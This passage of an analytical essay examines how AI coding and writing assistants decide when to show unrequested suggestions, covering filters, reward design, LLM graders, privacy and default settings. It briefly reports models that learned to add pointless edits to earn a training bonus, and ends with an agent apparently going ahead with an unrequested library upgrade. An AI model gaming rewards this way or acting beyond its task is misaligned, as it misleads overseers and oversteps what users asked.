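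4. The suggestion appears if this estimate is above the display threshold.

The first stage saves computing time, but it has much less information because it doesn't see the suggestion. The researchers compared the models by their AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen accepted suggestion higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.63 for the model that couldn't see the suggestion and 0.78 for the one that could.

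AUC is more informative than accuracy here. The better model predicted 81% of reactions correctly, but predicting "reject" every time would have been right 79% of the time.

This is what would have happened to 1,000 suggestions at the filter's most aggressive reported setting, which hides 52.9% of them:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 suggestions | 225 | 775 | 22.5% |
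| The 529 hidden | 46 | 483 | 8.7% |
| The 471 still shown | 179 | 292 | 38% |

The filter removes 62% of the rejected suggestions, but also 46 of the 225 that people accepted, or about a fifth.

The paper gives a new acceptance rate of 45.6% instead of 38%, and the difference seems to be a slip in its formula. Hidden suggestions that people would have accepted make up 4.6% of *all* suggestions (52.9% × 8.7%). The correct calculation subtracts those 4.6 percentage points from the original 22.5:

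(22.5 − 4.6) / 0.471 = 38.0%

The paper's formula instead takes 4.6% *of* the 22.5, which removes only about one percentage point:

22.5 × (1 − 0.046) / 0.471 = 45.6%

The same error appears in the results for a less strict setting, which hides 25.3% of suggestions. The paper reports that the acceptance rate rises by 7.2 percentage points, but its own figures imply a rise of 5.8. This setting would have hidden only about 6% of the accepted suggestions.

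Losing a fifth of the accepted suggestions can still be worthwhile. In the earlier coding example, a rejected suggestion wasted 3.5 seconds and an accepted one saved 10.5. At those invented timings, hiding the 483 rejected suggestions saves about 28 minutes, and hiding the 46 accepted ones loses about 8 minutes.

The researchers say GitHub adopted a minimal version of this filter. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) announced better filtering and a faster language model together and reported a 6% relative rise in the acceptance rate, so the effect of the filtering can't be separated from that of the model.

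Filters can also change the behaviour they were trained to predict. JetBrains tested a filter that blocks requests before the model generates anything, on about 3,500 people programming in Kotlin. It blocked about 20% of the requests it received, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think people used completion differently and created more opportunities for it, a change that an estimate from old logs can't capture.

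### Training the model itself

Instead of filtering out bad suggestions, Cursor trains its suggestion model not to make them. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple reward, a number that training tries to increase:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts a suggestion | 0.75 |
| The user rejects a suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model suggests nothing | 0 |

If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

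0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has an expected reward above zero, the reward for silence, only when the chance that the user accepts it is more than 25%. The rewards therefore set a display threshold of 25% without anyone coding it as a separate rule. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection.

The model learns through a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and here the policy is the model. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely and actions that led to low rewards less likely.

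Suppose that in 100 similar situations the model makes 50 suggestions, of which users accept 20 (40%) and reject 30. The total reward is 20 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, so training makes suggestions more likely in such situations. If users had accepted only 5 of the 50, the total would have been −7.5, and training would have made silence more likely.

This calculation assumes that the suggestions came from the version of the model being trained. But after each update, the log contains reactions to the previous version's suggestions. For example, if the previous version kept offering whole functions where people wanted one line, their rejections are a good reason to train the model to stop, but they don't reliably predict how people will react to single lines once it has.

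Cursor therefore gives users new versions of its model throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Updating this often is practical only with a lot of users, and Cursor's model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model, described earlier, makes 21% fewer suggestions. If its 28% higher acceptance rate is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before. To achieve this, a system that only filters suggestions would have to remove almost none that users would have accepted. Retraining can also improve the suggestions that remain.

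Jackson and colleagues don't report how many people the comparison covered or how useful the accepted suggestions were. Their actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce the bias towards short suggestions.

### Using a second model as a judge

Cursor's method needs users to react to every new version. GitHub trains its next-edit suggestions partly with a grader, a large language model that rates proposed edits. A grader can rate suggestions that no user has seen and assess whether silence was the right choice.

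GitHub found early on that learning when to stay silent depends heavily on the training data. It first trained a model on pull requests, which show a finished change but not the steps that led to it, and contain almost no cases where the right action is to leave the code alone. That model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded volunteers' editing sessions, and found that a smaller amount of carefully chosen data worked better than a larger amount of mixed quality.

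*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft's VS Code and AI teams, explains a later version of the grader. During training, the model makes eight attempts at each recorded situation, and each attempt passes or fails:

- If the reference answer is to make no edit, silence passes and any edit fails.
- If the reference answer is an edit but the model stays silent, a separate judge scores whether silence was reasonable. The pass mark is 0.5 out of 1.
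- If both contain an edit, a judge scores its quality, and the pass mark is 0.8.

Silence therefore needs a lower score to pass than an edit does. Microsoft's researchers report that leniency towards silence in ambiguous cases produced models that did better with real users, but they give no figures.

The researchers also tried a bonus for responses that contained several edits, because the editor can show the later ones without another request to the model. Models trained with the bonus learned to add pointless edits, such as trivial comments, so the researchers dropped it and left the judgement of how many edits were appropriate to the grader.

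A grader still depends on users' reactions. Microsoft adjusted the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to match recorded acceptances and rejections more closely. If people accept wrong code because it looks clean, the adjusted grader may approve it too.

GitHub reports the results of three releases of its next-edit model in 2025, each compared with the version before it. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the changes are relative and that the acceptance rate is a share of the suggestions shown.

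| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

After developers complained about too many suggestions, the May release removed nearly a fifth of them with no apparent drop in the number accepted, much like Cursor's model. The November release removed more, and may have removed a few that people wanted. It also responded faster, so better decisions about when to stay silent don't fully explain its higher acceptance rate.

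### Not offering the same thing twice

Microsoft also tested a much simpler way to use feedback. In the newer system, a programmer could ignore a suggestion shown as ghost text and then see it again as a next-edit suggestion. The researchers changed the editor to stop these repeats.

In a randomised experiment that kept the model fixed, this change reduced the number of suggestions each user actively dismissed by 22.4%. The number accepted fell by 1.5%, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 7.4% to a rise of 4.4%, so the change may not have reduced acceptances.

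On its own, the new model increased dismissals by 12.2%. With four changes to the editor, including remembering a single refusal, dismissals fell by 10.1% compared with the old system, though that result is not statistically significant after correcting for testing 12 measures at once. Remembering a single refusal is less impressive than retraining a model on millions of reactions, but it takes so little computing that Clippy could have done it, and it is easy to explain and unlikely to hide something new that the user wants.

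### Planning several keystrokes ahead

The methods so far treat each suggestion separately, but an assistant that waits for one more letter may be able to make a better suggestion. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024), a study from Meta, tested whether planning over a whole sentence helps.

Suppose someone has typed "th" and is equally likely to mean "this" or "they". Suppose also that typing a letter takes one unit of time, and that looking at a suggestion takes 0.12 units plus 0.4 for each letter in it.

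- Suggesting a word now gains 2 − 0.8 − 0.12 = 1.08 if it is right and loses 0.92 if it is wrong. The average gain is 0.08.
- If the guess is wrong, the assistant gets another chance after the third letter, when it knows the word. That suggestion gains 1 − 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.48. Half of this, added to the 0.08, gives an average total of 0.32.
- Waiting for the third letter from the start gains 0.48.

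An assistant that considers only the current moment makes the suggestion, because 0.08 is more than nothing. One that plans ahead waits.

Waiting is better in this example only because reading is assumed to be so slow. Chitnis and colleagues initially estimated the reading cost at about 0.08 units per letter. At that cost, suggesting a word immediately is better (1.12 against 0.80). Even at the costs where planning mattered most, it changed the best choice in only about 2% of the situations they simulated.

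The researchers then trained several planning systems for an idealised user who never mistypes and accepts every correct suggestion. The best system scored 9.37, and a fixed display threshold of 30% scored 9.27. The difference was within the margin of error, so they found no evidence that planning was better than the threshold.

To check their assumptions, Chitnis and colleagues had nine people type 42 sentences with and without suggestions. They compared how long people took to press the same key at the same point. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50, and longer suggestions didn't cause longer delays. When the researchers put rounded versions of these delays into the simulation, the best threshold was zero, which means the assistant should always show its best guess.

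I would be wary of designing a keyboard around that result.

The nine people were typing sentences the researchers had given them, so they already knew the next word. The researchers also measured only the delay before the next keypress. Programmers in the earlier Copilot study spent an average of 4 seconds on suggestions they checked before accepting, about 80 times as long as the 50 milliseconds measured here. The simulation also combined delays measured on a keyboard with the much slower writing speed of a system that reads handwriting movements through muscle signals. Writing with that system takes 521 milliseconds per letter, so a fast typist would save less time for each letter they didn't have to type.

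Chitnis and colleagues point out that users don't like suggestions that are always on. They recommend that future work on planning aim for a better user experience, not just speed.

### Would a personal filter do better?

Developers disagree about how often they want suggestions. Some told GitHub that its next-edit model made suggestions too readily, while others wanted it to make them immediately and continuously. De Moor and colleagues examined cases their filters had got wrong and found that acceptance often depended on personal taste. A filter with information about the user should therefore predict acceptance better.

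Personalizing the model to each programmer has so far produced only a small measured gain. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, adding the programmer's identity and training on her earlier sessions raised the model's AUC for predicting acceptance from 0.780 to 0.795. Given 100 pairs of one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the model would rank the accepted one higher in one or two more pairs than before.

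Knowing what the programmer was doing at that moment helped far more, raising accuracy from 62% to 84% in the earlier test with 21 programmers. The two results use different measures and data, but they suggest that one person's needs vary a lot from minute to minute. A personal filter that learns only their average preference would not account for those changes.

Data about any one person is also scarce. When the researchers trained their model on 1% of the data, or 1,688 suggestions, its AUC was about 0.69. At the rate programmers in this study saw suggestions, one person would need nearly 11 weeks to see that many. A person's own data might be more useful for predicting her reactions, but a filter trained on it alone would probably start out worse than one trained on everyone's. A sensible compromise is a shared model with a small personal adjustment, such as a higher or lower threshold.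 GitHub says it is exploring next-edit suggestions that become more or less restrained depending on how each developer reacts.

### The price in privacy

To predict better, a system needs more information about the user and her work. When the Delft researchers' filter used only details such as the document's length and the time since the last completion, it recognised 1.4% of the automatic suggestions that developers went on to reject. Adding a few facts about the text near the cursor raised this to between 62% and 65%, and reading the surrounding code raised it to 73%.

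Code can contain trade secrets and passwords. The Delft team collected it only from people who opted in, which reduced more than a million requests to about 200,000 usable ones, and European privacy law prevented the team from sharing the data. JetBrains collected code for training its filters only from its own staff. It didn't release those filters, because a model can memorise sensitive text and later reproduce it.

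Copilot's users may not have realised how much the log could contain. According to thakkarparth007, the 2022 extension captured the code around the cursor 30 seconds after a user accepted *or rejected* a suggestion. In the versions examined, opting out kept these snippets on the user's own machine.

Al Awad and colleagues avoided this problem by using only data on the programmer's behaviour. This protects trade secrets better than it protects the programmer, because an employer could use the same data to judge her performance. Recording what she is thinking about would be even more intrusive. The 21 programmers in one study labelled their own activities every day, but few people would do that to get better suggestions.

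### Hidden suggestions produce no feedback

When a filter hides a suggestion, nobody can accept it, so the log contains no evidence that the filter was wrong. Suppose a programmer rejects many suggestions while working on code she knows well, and the filter becomes stricter. If she then moves to an unfamiliar library, she may want help, but the filter now hides most suggestions, so she has little chance to show that by accepting them.

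Cursor's reward has the same weakness. Silence always earns zero, whether the user wanted no suggestion or badly needed one. If the model almost never makes suggestions in some situation, it gets almost no user reactions from which it could learn to make more.

JetBrains switches off its existing filters while it collects training data, to get a fairer sample. De Moor and colleagues report that this seriously harms the user experience, which limits how much data can be collected this way.

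The system can instead show a small random share of the suggestions that its filter would hide. In simulation, Chitnis and colleagues similarly collected training data with a fixed threshold but took a random action 5% of the time. If the system shows 5% of these suggestions, each one shown represents 20 that the filter would hide, so the company can estimate how many wanted suggestions the filter removes.

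With the aggressive filter above, this would mean showing about 26 extra suggestions per 1,000. Users would reject about 24 of them, which would waste less than a minute and a half at the invented timings. To estimate the acceptance rate of hidden suggestions to within one percentage point, a company would need to show about 3,000 of them at random. That would take about 120,000 suggestions in all, which a large product could collect in minutes.

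Displaying suggestions at random yields far too little feedback from one person to correct a personal filter. Someone who would otherwise see 1,872 suggestions in four weeks would get about 50 random ones and accept perhaps four. Random display can correct a shared filter much more easily, because many people contribute feedback. It is unsuitable for suggestions that the system hides because they might be dangerous, such as insecure code.

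### People who leave and habits that stay

People who dislike an assistant enough to switch it off disappear from the log. Suppose 80 users accept 30% of suggestions and 20 irritated users accept 5%, so the average is 25%. If the irritated users leave, the average rises to 30% even though the product is no better. A system that learns from the remaining users will gradually suit them better, but it will become even less suitable for anyone who might have come back.

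A company can avoid part of this problem by randomly assigning people to different versions and counting everyone, including those who stop using suggestions. Microsoft's experiments come close to this. They compare the average number of accepted suggestions per user and the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days.

Habits make feedback harder to interpret. Someone who has spent three years with suggestions after every pause may have learned to stop typing and wait for one. A system trained on the log of her pauses and acceptances will learn to make suggestions at every pause. She might have been just as happy requesting them with a keyboard shortcut if she had started with one.

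The Delft data show how an old setting can affect what looks like a preference. The tool made automatic suggestions only after certain characters, so developers had to ask for help everywhere else. Where they asked therefore depended on where the tool had been silent as well as where they wanted help. Most of Microsoft's experiments lasted one or two weeks, which is probably too short for people to lose old habits. Comparing new users, or keeping groups on different settings for months, would give a better idea of what people prefer.

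### Better signals than pressing Tab

Other reactions can reveal things that acceptance and rejection miss, though each has its own weakness.

| Signal | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a suggestion | She wanted help and the assistant was silent | Only people who know the shortcut use it |
| Pressing Escape | She noticed the suggestion and wanted it gone | Rare, since typing on also dismisses it |
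| Rejecting within 0.3 seconds | The timing was bad | She can't have read it, so her reaction is no guide to its content |
| Undoing an acceptance at once | The text was wrong or she pressed Tab by accident | Misses errors that nobody notices |
| Deleting the text later | The suggestion was no lasting use | Her plans may have changed |
| Snoozing suggestions for a while | She wants quiet now | Doesn't identify which suggestion annoyed her |
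| Stating a preference in settings | She wants more or fewer suggestions overall | Too general to judge a single suggestion |

Requests are especially useful because they are one of the few signals that an assistant has been too quiet. The Delft researchers counted every request as a moment when the developer wanted help, even if she rejected the result. Requests with rejected results made up 47% of the moments they counted as wanted in their test data. If a filter were trained only on acceptance, these requests would count as examples of when to stay silent.

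Undo and snooze are rarer than ordinary rejections but probably more serious, so a designer could penalize them more heavily. Suppose Cursor's example reward gave −5 when a suggestion led someone to snooze the assistant. In situations where 1 in 100 suggestions did so, the assistant would show a suggestion only if its chance of being accepted was above about 30%, rather than 25%. The −5 is arbitrary, but giving a snooze the same penalty as an ordinary rejection is arbitrary too, because it assumes that someone who snoozes the assistant is no more annoyed than someone who keeps typing.

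Asking people directly avoids guessing what a keystroke means, but they may not notice small changes. Microsoft sent a survey to about 200 heavy users during an internal trial of its new model. Of the 25 who replied, 22 noticed no difference in quality and three thought it had improved.

Their written comments were more useful. Some complained that suggestions intercepted the Tab key, and one complained that suggestions restored text they had just deleted. The log could be misleading in both cases. If someone presses Tab to indent a line and gets a suggestion instead, the log records that they accepted it.

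## What should the default setting be?

Even an assistant that learns well from its users needs a default setting for the first day, and many people will never change it. Phrase suggestions in prose should probably be off by default, as long as people get an easy chance to switch them on. Spelling underlines should stay on, and code completion can start on if its display threshold is fairly high.

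### The autonomy argument

The case for caution rests on users' autonomy and has four steps:

1. Unrequested suggestions take attention and can change what people write.
2. Most people keep the setting that a product comes with.
3. The company that picks the default therefore decides for most users whether they bear those costs.
4. A company that decides for other people should pick what they would pick if they knew the effects, or make it as easy as possible for them to choose.

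Only the last step is a moral claim. Leaving a feature on raises usage figures, so the company isn't a neutral judge of what users would want, though it might reply that it can set up its own product however it likes. *Imposing AI* (2025) goes further, classifying AI features that are on by default and hard to remove as a deceptive design pattern called "Bad Defaults". One of its examples is the exercise-tracking app Strava, which added AI comments to people's activities without a way to turn them off.

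The case for leaving suggestions off by default is stronger for some kinds of help than for others. Predicted words slow many phone typists down and make captions more predictable, whereas an underline marking a possible mistake takes only a glance. The finding that suggestions can shift opinions would matter most, but it comes from assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted.

### Do most people keep the default?

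The best-known evidence from software is an informal study from the early days of personal computers. Spool (2011) recalls in *Do users change their settings?* that his team asked people to send in the file where Microsoft Word stored their settings, and several hundred did. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings.

That included autosave, which was off because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, expecting someone to give him the real defaults later, and nobody did. Some of these users, when the team interviewed them, assumed there was a reason for the setting, and several said, "Microsoft must know what they are doing".

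In a more careful study, *User Customization of a Word Processor*, Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) found almost the opposite. They collected the settings of 101 WordPerfect users after 28 days, without telling them beforehand that the study was about customization. Of these users, 92% had customized something, and 37% had changed how often the program made backups.

The two results are partly compatible, because WordPerfect users mostly changed things they could see. While 77% customized the button bar at the top of the window, only 4% changed the menus. A checkbox several menus deep is probably more like the settings in Spool's study. Even so, the difference over backups is hard to explain. Spool says little about who sent in their files, while Page and colleagues recruited registered users who agreed to a month-long study and may have been unusually engaged.

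Outside software, defaults have a large but not overwhelming average effect. In a review of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, summarized by Columbia Business School, preselecting an option shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. Suppose people would otherwise split evenly between having suggestions on and off. At the upper figure, about 63 out of 100 people would have them on if that were the default, and 37 if it weren't, so the company's choice would determine the setting for 26 of them. If Spool's users were equally reluctant to change a setting in either direction, it would determine the setting for at least 90 out of 100.

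"Most users" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may be right for a setting that people never see. Someone filling in a form about pensions or organ donation at least knows that there is a choice. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports that making the desired action the default helped more when people had to decide quickly, and made little or no difference when they had longer. Someone halfway through an urgent email is unlikely to spend long in a settings menu.

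Programmers may be an exception. In Spool's study, programmers and designers had often changed more than 40% of the options. Page and colleagues found no significant link between people's jobs and how much they customized, but only about ten of their participants were programmers. If Spool is right, the default matters less for code completion than for phrase prediction, because programmers are better at turning off what they don't want.

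### Keeping a setting isn't the same as wanting it

People who leave suggestions on may not be content with them, though a company might argue that they must be. The autosave story and research on privacy settings are both good reasons to doubt that argument. According to *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), most participants in a study of Google's activity controls had kept the default settings, yet most also thought Google's default storage periods were longer than necessary.

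People change defaults when they see a reason to. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on secure defaults, mentions a study in which people often changed their wireless network settings. It also suggests that people may treat a default as information about what is reasonable. If so, a company can mislead users through the default it chooses, even if it says nothing false.

Explaining the choice of default would help. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate. A note next to the checkbox could say, "Off because some people find predictions distracting". If Word's settings page had said "Nobody has decided this yet" about autosave, users couldn't have mistaken the default for a deliberate choice.

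### Microsoft changes its default

Microsoft has recently moved in the direction the autonomy argument supports. It announced text predictions for Outlook in December 2020, then told organisations that people writing in English in Word would see them without having to ask once the feature arrived (Microsoft, 2021).

The company began to reverse this on 1 July 2025. According to Microsoft's *Text Prediction turned off by default in Outlook* (2025), the change covered everyone using the new Outlook for Windows or Outlook on the web, including people who had predictions on. On phones, it applied only to new users. On 1 September 2026, Microsoft announced that predictions would also be off by default in Word, classic Outlook for Windows and Outlook for Mac.

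Microsoft's *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook* says that some people find the suggestions useful and others prefer to write without them, but it gives no numbers. Reports of the customer feedback behind the decision differ on how common the second preference is. *降低打字干扰* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes surveys in which some users found predictions disruptive and preferred to finish their own text. Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* (2026) reports that people generally prefer to type their own text. WinFuture's *Microsoft schaltet Textvorschläge in Word und Outlook aus* (2026) adds that the proposed phrases often didn't suit a person's style or a company's tone. None of this establishes what most users want, but Microsoft, given the data it has, presumably wouldn't switch off a feature that most people valued.

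Microsoft also promises "more flexibility" in its post, but changing a default doesn't add any options. People could already turn predictions off if they found the setting. Office Watch calls finding it a scavenger hunt, since it is in a different place in each program. In Word for Windows, it is among the advanced editing options, although people can also click an indicator on the status bar. Prof (2025), in *Need to Turn of Predictive Text In Email*, reports searching the settings of Outlook for Mac without success. A moderator replied that the option was in the Edit menu, under spelling and grammar.

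Switching predictions off for existing users can override a deliberate choice, because some of them turned predictions on themselves. Microsoft's 2025 change treated these users the same as those who had never touched the setting, and administrators couldn't reverse it for their organisations. It would be better to record whether a user has ever set the option by hand and leave those settings alone. Office Watch finds the announcement for Word unclear about whether existing installations will change.

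### Off switches at Apple and Google

Apple has the opposite problem in its Mail program, where at least one experienced user couldn't find a way to turn off the AI writing controls. Moren (2026), a technology journalist and novelist, wrote in November in *Get rid of Siri AI's aggressive writing controls in Mail* that the controls had appeared in a short reply he was drafting on his Mac. A reader told him to open Screen Time, which Apple designed largely for parental controls, turn on its content restrictions, and switch off "Writing Assistance" in a submenu for Siri. He then had to close and reopen his draft.

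This is one person's experience, so it can't show how many people dislike the controls. But if a professional technology writer needs a stranger's help to find the off switch, having one isn't enough. Apple can infer very little about what users prefer from the fact that they leave the feature on.

Google's case is more mixed. Google (2026) introduced a bar at the bottom of documents in Google Docs, where people can type requests to Gemini, its AI model. By June, the bar was annoying some users. eWeek's *How to Turn Off Gemini in Google Docs* attributes this to the bar's position, which makes it easy to trigger by accident. The bar doesn't propose any text, so it is closer to a marker than to ghost text. It is also fairly easy to remove. Lafayette College's *Disabling Gemini smart features in Google Workspace* explains that users can hide it in every document through the bottom bar preferences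 in the Gemini menu.

Removing more of Google's AI is harder because some switches control too many features. Pacific University's *How to Turn Off AI Features in Your Google Apps* warns that disabling "smart features" also disables many older tools, such as spelling and grammar suggestions. Engadget's *How to de-Gemini your Google apps* reports that Gmail has separate settings for spelling, autocorrect and predicted phrases, but that Google's other office apps lack such fine control. Turning Gemini off in Docs also stops Calendar from automatically showing events from Gmail. A writer who wants spell-checking but no AI prose may therefore keep both, and Google's figures would include her as a user of smart features.

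Institutions can also change the default. Google began enabling Gemini in its office apps for education in February 2026, and Middlebury, a college in Vermont, switched it off that month while it consulted staff and students (Smith, 2026). This gave people time to discuss the feature, but meanwhile nobody there could choose to use it in those apps.

### The case for leaving suggestions on

People can't choose a feature they have never heard of. *Influencing Software Usage*, a paper from the late 1990s, points out that people will use a feature less if it is off by default. Most people would probably have wanted autosave, for example, if they had known about it. In the WordPerfect study, the ruler for margins and tabs was hidden at first, and 25% of participants changed their settings to show it permanently. Many of the others may have had no use for a ruler, but some probably didn't know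 it was there.

The people who need help most may be the least likely to look for it. A student who struggles with spelling may not know that a word processor can predict words. Microsoft seems to share this worry about its AI assistant, since its *Copilot entry point changes in Word and handoff to Agent in chat* (2026) lists better discoverability among the reasons for changing how people open Copilot.

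Some people also want suggestions back when they disappear. In *text predictions*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Theissen (2026) asked how to restore them in Outlook because ticking the box hadn't worked.

Counting how many people want the feature is one way to choose a default, but it ignores how much each person gains or loses and how likely they are to correct a bad default. Microsoft's *Let Word Do It*, an old blog post about Word's automatic features, argues that there is no "average" user and that defaults should satisfy most people. Someone who dislikes grey text sees it constantly and has a reason to look for the switch, but someone who has never seen it has no such reason, even if they would like it.

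Suppose half of the people who dislike suggestions would turn them off, but only 10% of those who would like them would find a hidden setting and turn them on. On is the better default if

share who want them × 0.9 × benefit > share who don't × 0.5 × cost

The left side is the help that people miss when the default is off, and the right side is the annoyance that people put up with when it is on. With invented numbers, this is how many users would have to want suggestions before on became the better default:

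| Situation | Share who must want suggestions |
|---|---|
| Benefit equals cost, and the off switch is easy to find | 36% |
| The same, but only 10% of people who dislike suggestions find the off switch | 50% |
| The same as the top row, but people who want suggestions gain three times as much as others lose | 16% |
| The same as the top row, but half of those who want suggestions turn them on after a clear offer | 50% |

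Turning a feature on by default can be right even when most people don't want it, especially if it helps a minority a great deal. But this argument depends on people being able to find the off switch. It is also much weaker if the company can tell people about the feature without turning it on for them.

### Five defaults and four users

A company can set its assistant to show every suggestion, show only those above a high threshold, show a silent marker, wait for a request, or ask users what they prefer when they first open the program. The best default looks quite different for a dyslexic student writing an essay, a novelist, a programmer working in unfamiliar code, and an expert working in familiar code.

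| Default | Dyslexic student | Novelist | Programmer, unfamiliar code | Expert, familiar code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Helps with spelling, but adds a lot to read | Worst option | Useful if she can check the code | Mostly a distraction |
| On above a high threshold | Less to read, but some help disappears | Quieter, though the phrases that remain are predictable | Hides some help she would want | Good fit |
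| Silent marker | Good, if one click gives the correction | Acceptable | Less useful than seeing the code | Acceptable |
| On request only | Poor for spelling | Good fit | Good once she knows she is stuck | Good fit |
| Choice at first use | Good, if the question is short and clear | Good | Hard to answer in advance | Good, but she may change the setting anyway |

The student's case is the best argument against making all help available only on request. She can't ask for a correction unless she knows that a word is wrong, and often she won't. But that doesn't mean she needs constant phrase predictions. If she reads slowly, a line of changing grey text could tire her more than it would other people. An underline that opens a short list of corrections may help her more.

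A high threshold interrupts the novelist less often but still lets through the ordinary phrases she may be trying to avoid. She would lose little if the program waited for her to ask for suggestions. She may still want to know about typos, so a single switch that turns off both predictions and spell-checking would serve her badly.

The two programmers could be the same person on different days. Judging by the earlier timings, unfamiliar code is a reason to show more suggestions only if the programmer can check them fairly quickly.

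No default is best in every column, but different kinds of help can have different defaults. Spelling underlines should be on because they help the student a lot and do the novelist little harm. Phrase predictions are the hardest to justify showing unasked, because they affect wording and often save little time. There is better evidence that code completion saves time, and a fairly high threshold for showing suggestions avoids most of the expert's annoyance while giving the other programmer a little less help.

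It also matters whether users chose the feature. A programmer who installs a completion tool has shown that she wants completions, but someone who has used Word for twenty years and finds grey suggested text in her letter after an update has not. The autonomy argument is strongest when a company adds suggestions to a program that people already depend on, as happened in all three cases above.

### Making the choice easier

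Asking users at first use avoids guessing, but they may not be able to answer. A new user doesn't know whether grey text will help her, and she probably opened the program to start writing. The experiments by White et al. suggest that this is when a preselected answer would influence her most.

It would be better to ask the writer after she has seen perhaps twenty suggestions, with no answer preselected. The program could offer to keep showing them, show them only when she presses a key, or stop. Another good solution is the manual mode of LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, which could show a small mark whenever the assistant would have stepped in. Similar marks could show a writer how often predictions would appear without making her read them.

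A single visible switch would help people whose preferences change later. WordPerfect users readily customized the button bar, which suggests that people will use a control if it is in front of them. Microsoft (2026) is adding an option to classic Outlook's File menu to turn Copilot on or off, so that people can manage it in the program where they use it. But the switch has to control one recognisable thing. Being able to find Google's smart-features setting doesn't help if turning it off also removes the spelling checker.

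A snooze button silences suggestions for a set time. It suits people who want quiet now but don't want to lose the feature, such as a programmer working through a difficult problem or a writer drafting an opening paragraph. Its weakness is that suggestions come back by themselves. If someone snoozes them every morning for a week, the program should offer to turn them off permanently.

Separate settings for each program or file type suit more lasting differences in what a user wants. The novelist could turn on predictions in email but not in her manuscript, and the programmer could allow completions in test files but not in code that handles passwords. Visual Studio has a narrower control of this kind, a checkbox for collapsing next-edit suggestions.

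People may not use a long list of settings. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) proposes options for a developer's job title, experience with AI, learning style and personal goals, as well as a short personality test. Developers do want some control. In the field study by Kuo and colleagues, preferences varied widely. One developer preferred to trigger help with a hotkey, and another wanted to choose between suggestions about performance, readability and security. Asking about such preferences directly would be faster than giving a personality test. Three clear levels, with the detailed options on a second page, would probably serve more people.

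### When learning replaces a choice

Defaults could seem unimportant in a system that learns from reactions, since it would soon adapt to each person. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unasked, even treats how much control a user wants to keep as a preference to learn. One example is "Always ask before purchases over \$50".

That example is reassuring if the user states the rule herself, but much less so if the assistant inferred a \$50 limit from purchases she hadn't complained about. The same distinction applies to suggestions. If a programmer has asked for completions, a system that learns to wait until she pauses is working out how to do what she asked. But if she has turned completions off and the system turns them back on because people like her usually accept them, it is overriding her decision.

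Accepted suggestions are a particularly poor reason to override a user's choices. The novelist might accept many predictions because they are in front of her and still think her book would be better without them. A system should therefore learn within limits the user has set, and only the user should be able to remove those limits.

An assistant that learns to make fewer suggestions can take away a choice, even though it seems safer. The dyslexic student may dismiss most suggestions because reading them is hard work, but rely on the few she accepts. If the suggestions gradually stop, she may conclude that the assistant can no longer help her. The assistant could prevent this with a short notice that it is showing fewer suggestions because she dismissed most of them, and a button to bring them back.

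## Does the same reasoning hold for assistants that edit and act on their own?

The same reasoning mostly holds, but unrequested work is harder to justify than an unrequested suggestion. A coding agent changes files and runs commands itself, so an unwanted action usually causes more trouble than an unwanted inline suggestion. The agent can also finish the task it was given and then mention whatever else it noticed, which gives the user most of the benefit at little risk.

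### From a grey line to a changed file

Unlike ghost text, an agent's edit is already in the project when the programmer first sees it. If she does nothing, it stays there, as with autocorrect. It may also be one of dozens of changes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write.

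Horvitz's formula still works, but unwanted actions have different consequences. Suppose an agent could tidy up a function that the programmer didn't mention. This saves her two minutes if she wants it and takes her one minute to undo if she doesn't, so the threshold is 1 / 3, or 33%. Now suppose she misses one unwanted edit in ten and later loses an hour to each one she misses. That adds an average of six minutes to the time lost per unwanted edit and raises the threshold to 7 / 9, or 78%. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

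Feedback also takes longer to arrive than it does for a completion, which users accept or reject within a few seconds. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Composer, Cursor's coding agent, gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect the wait to grow to several hours as agents take on longer tasks. They also expect clearer feedback, because users will be judging a complete result. But a complaint about a result with 40 edits may not identify which edit caused the problem.

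### A bug, an old library and a misleading name

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong due date on invoices. While reading the code, the agent finds that the project uses an outdated date library and that a function called `check_date` changes the date as well as checking it.

The numbers in this first example, the library upgrade, are invented. There is a 60% chance that the developer wants the upgrade, which would save her 30 minutes. An unwanted upgrade takes 10 minutes to undo and has a 5% chance of breaking something that takes eight hours to repair, so it wastes 34 minutes on average. Upgrading is better than doing nothing if the chance that she wants it is above 34 / 64, or 53%, so the agent should apparently go ahead.

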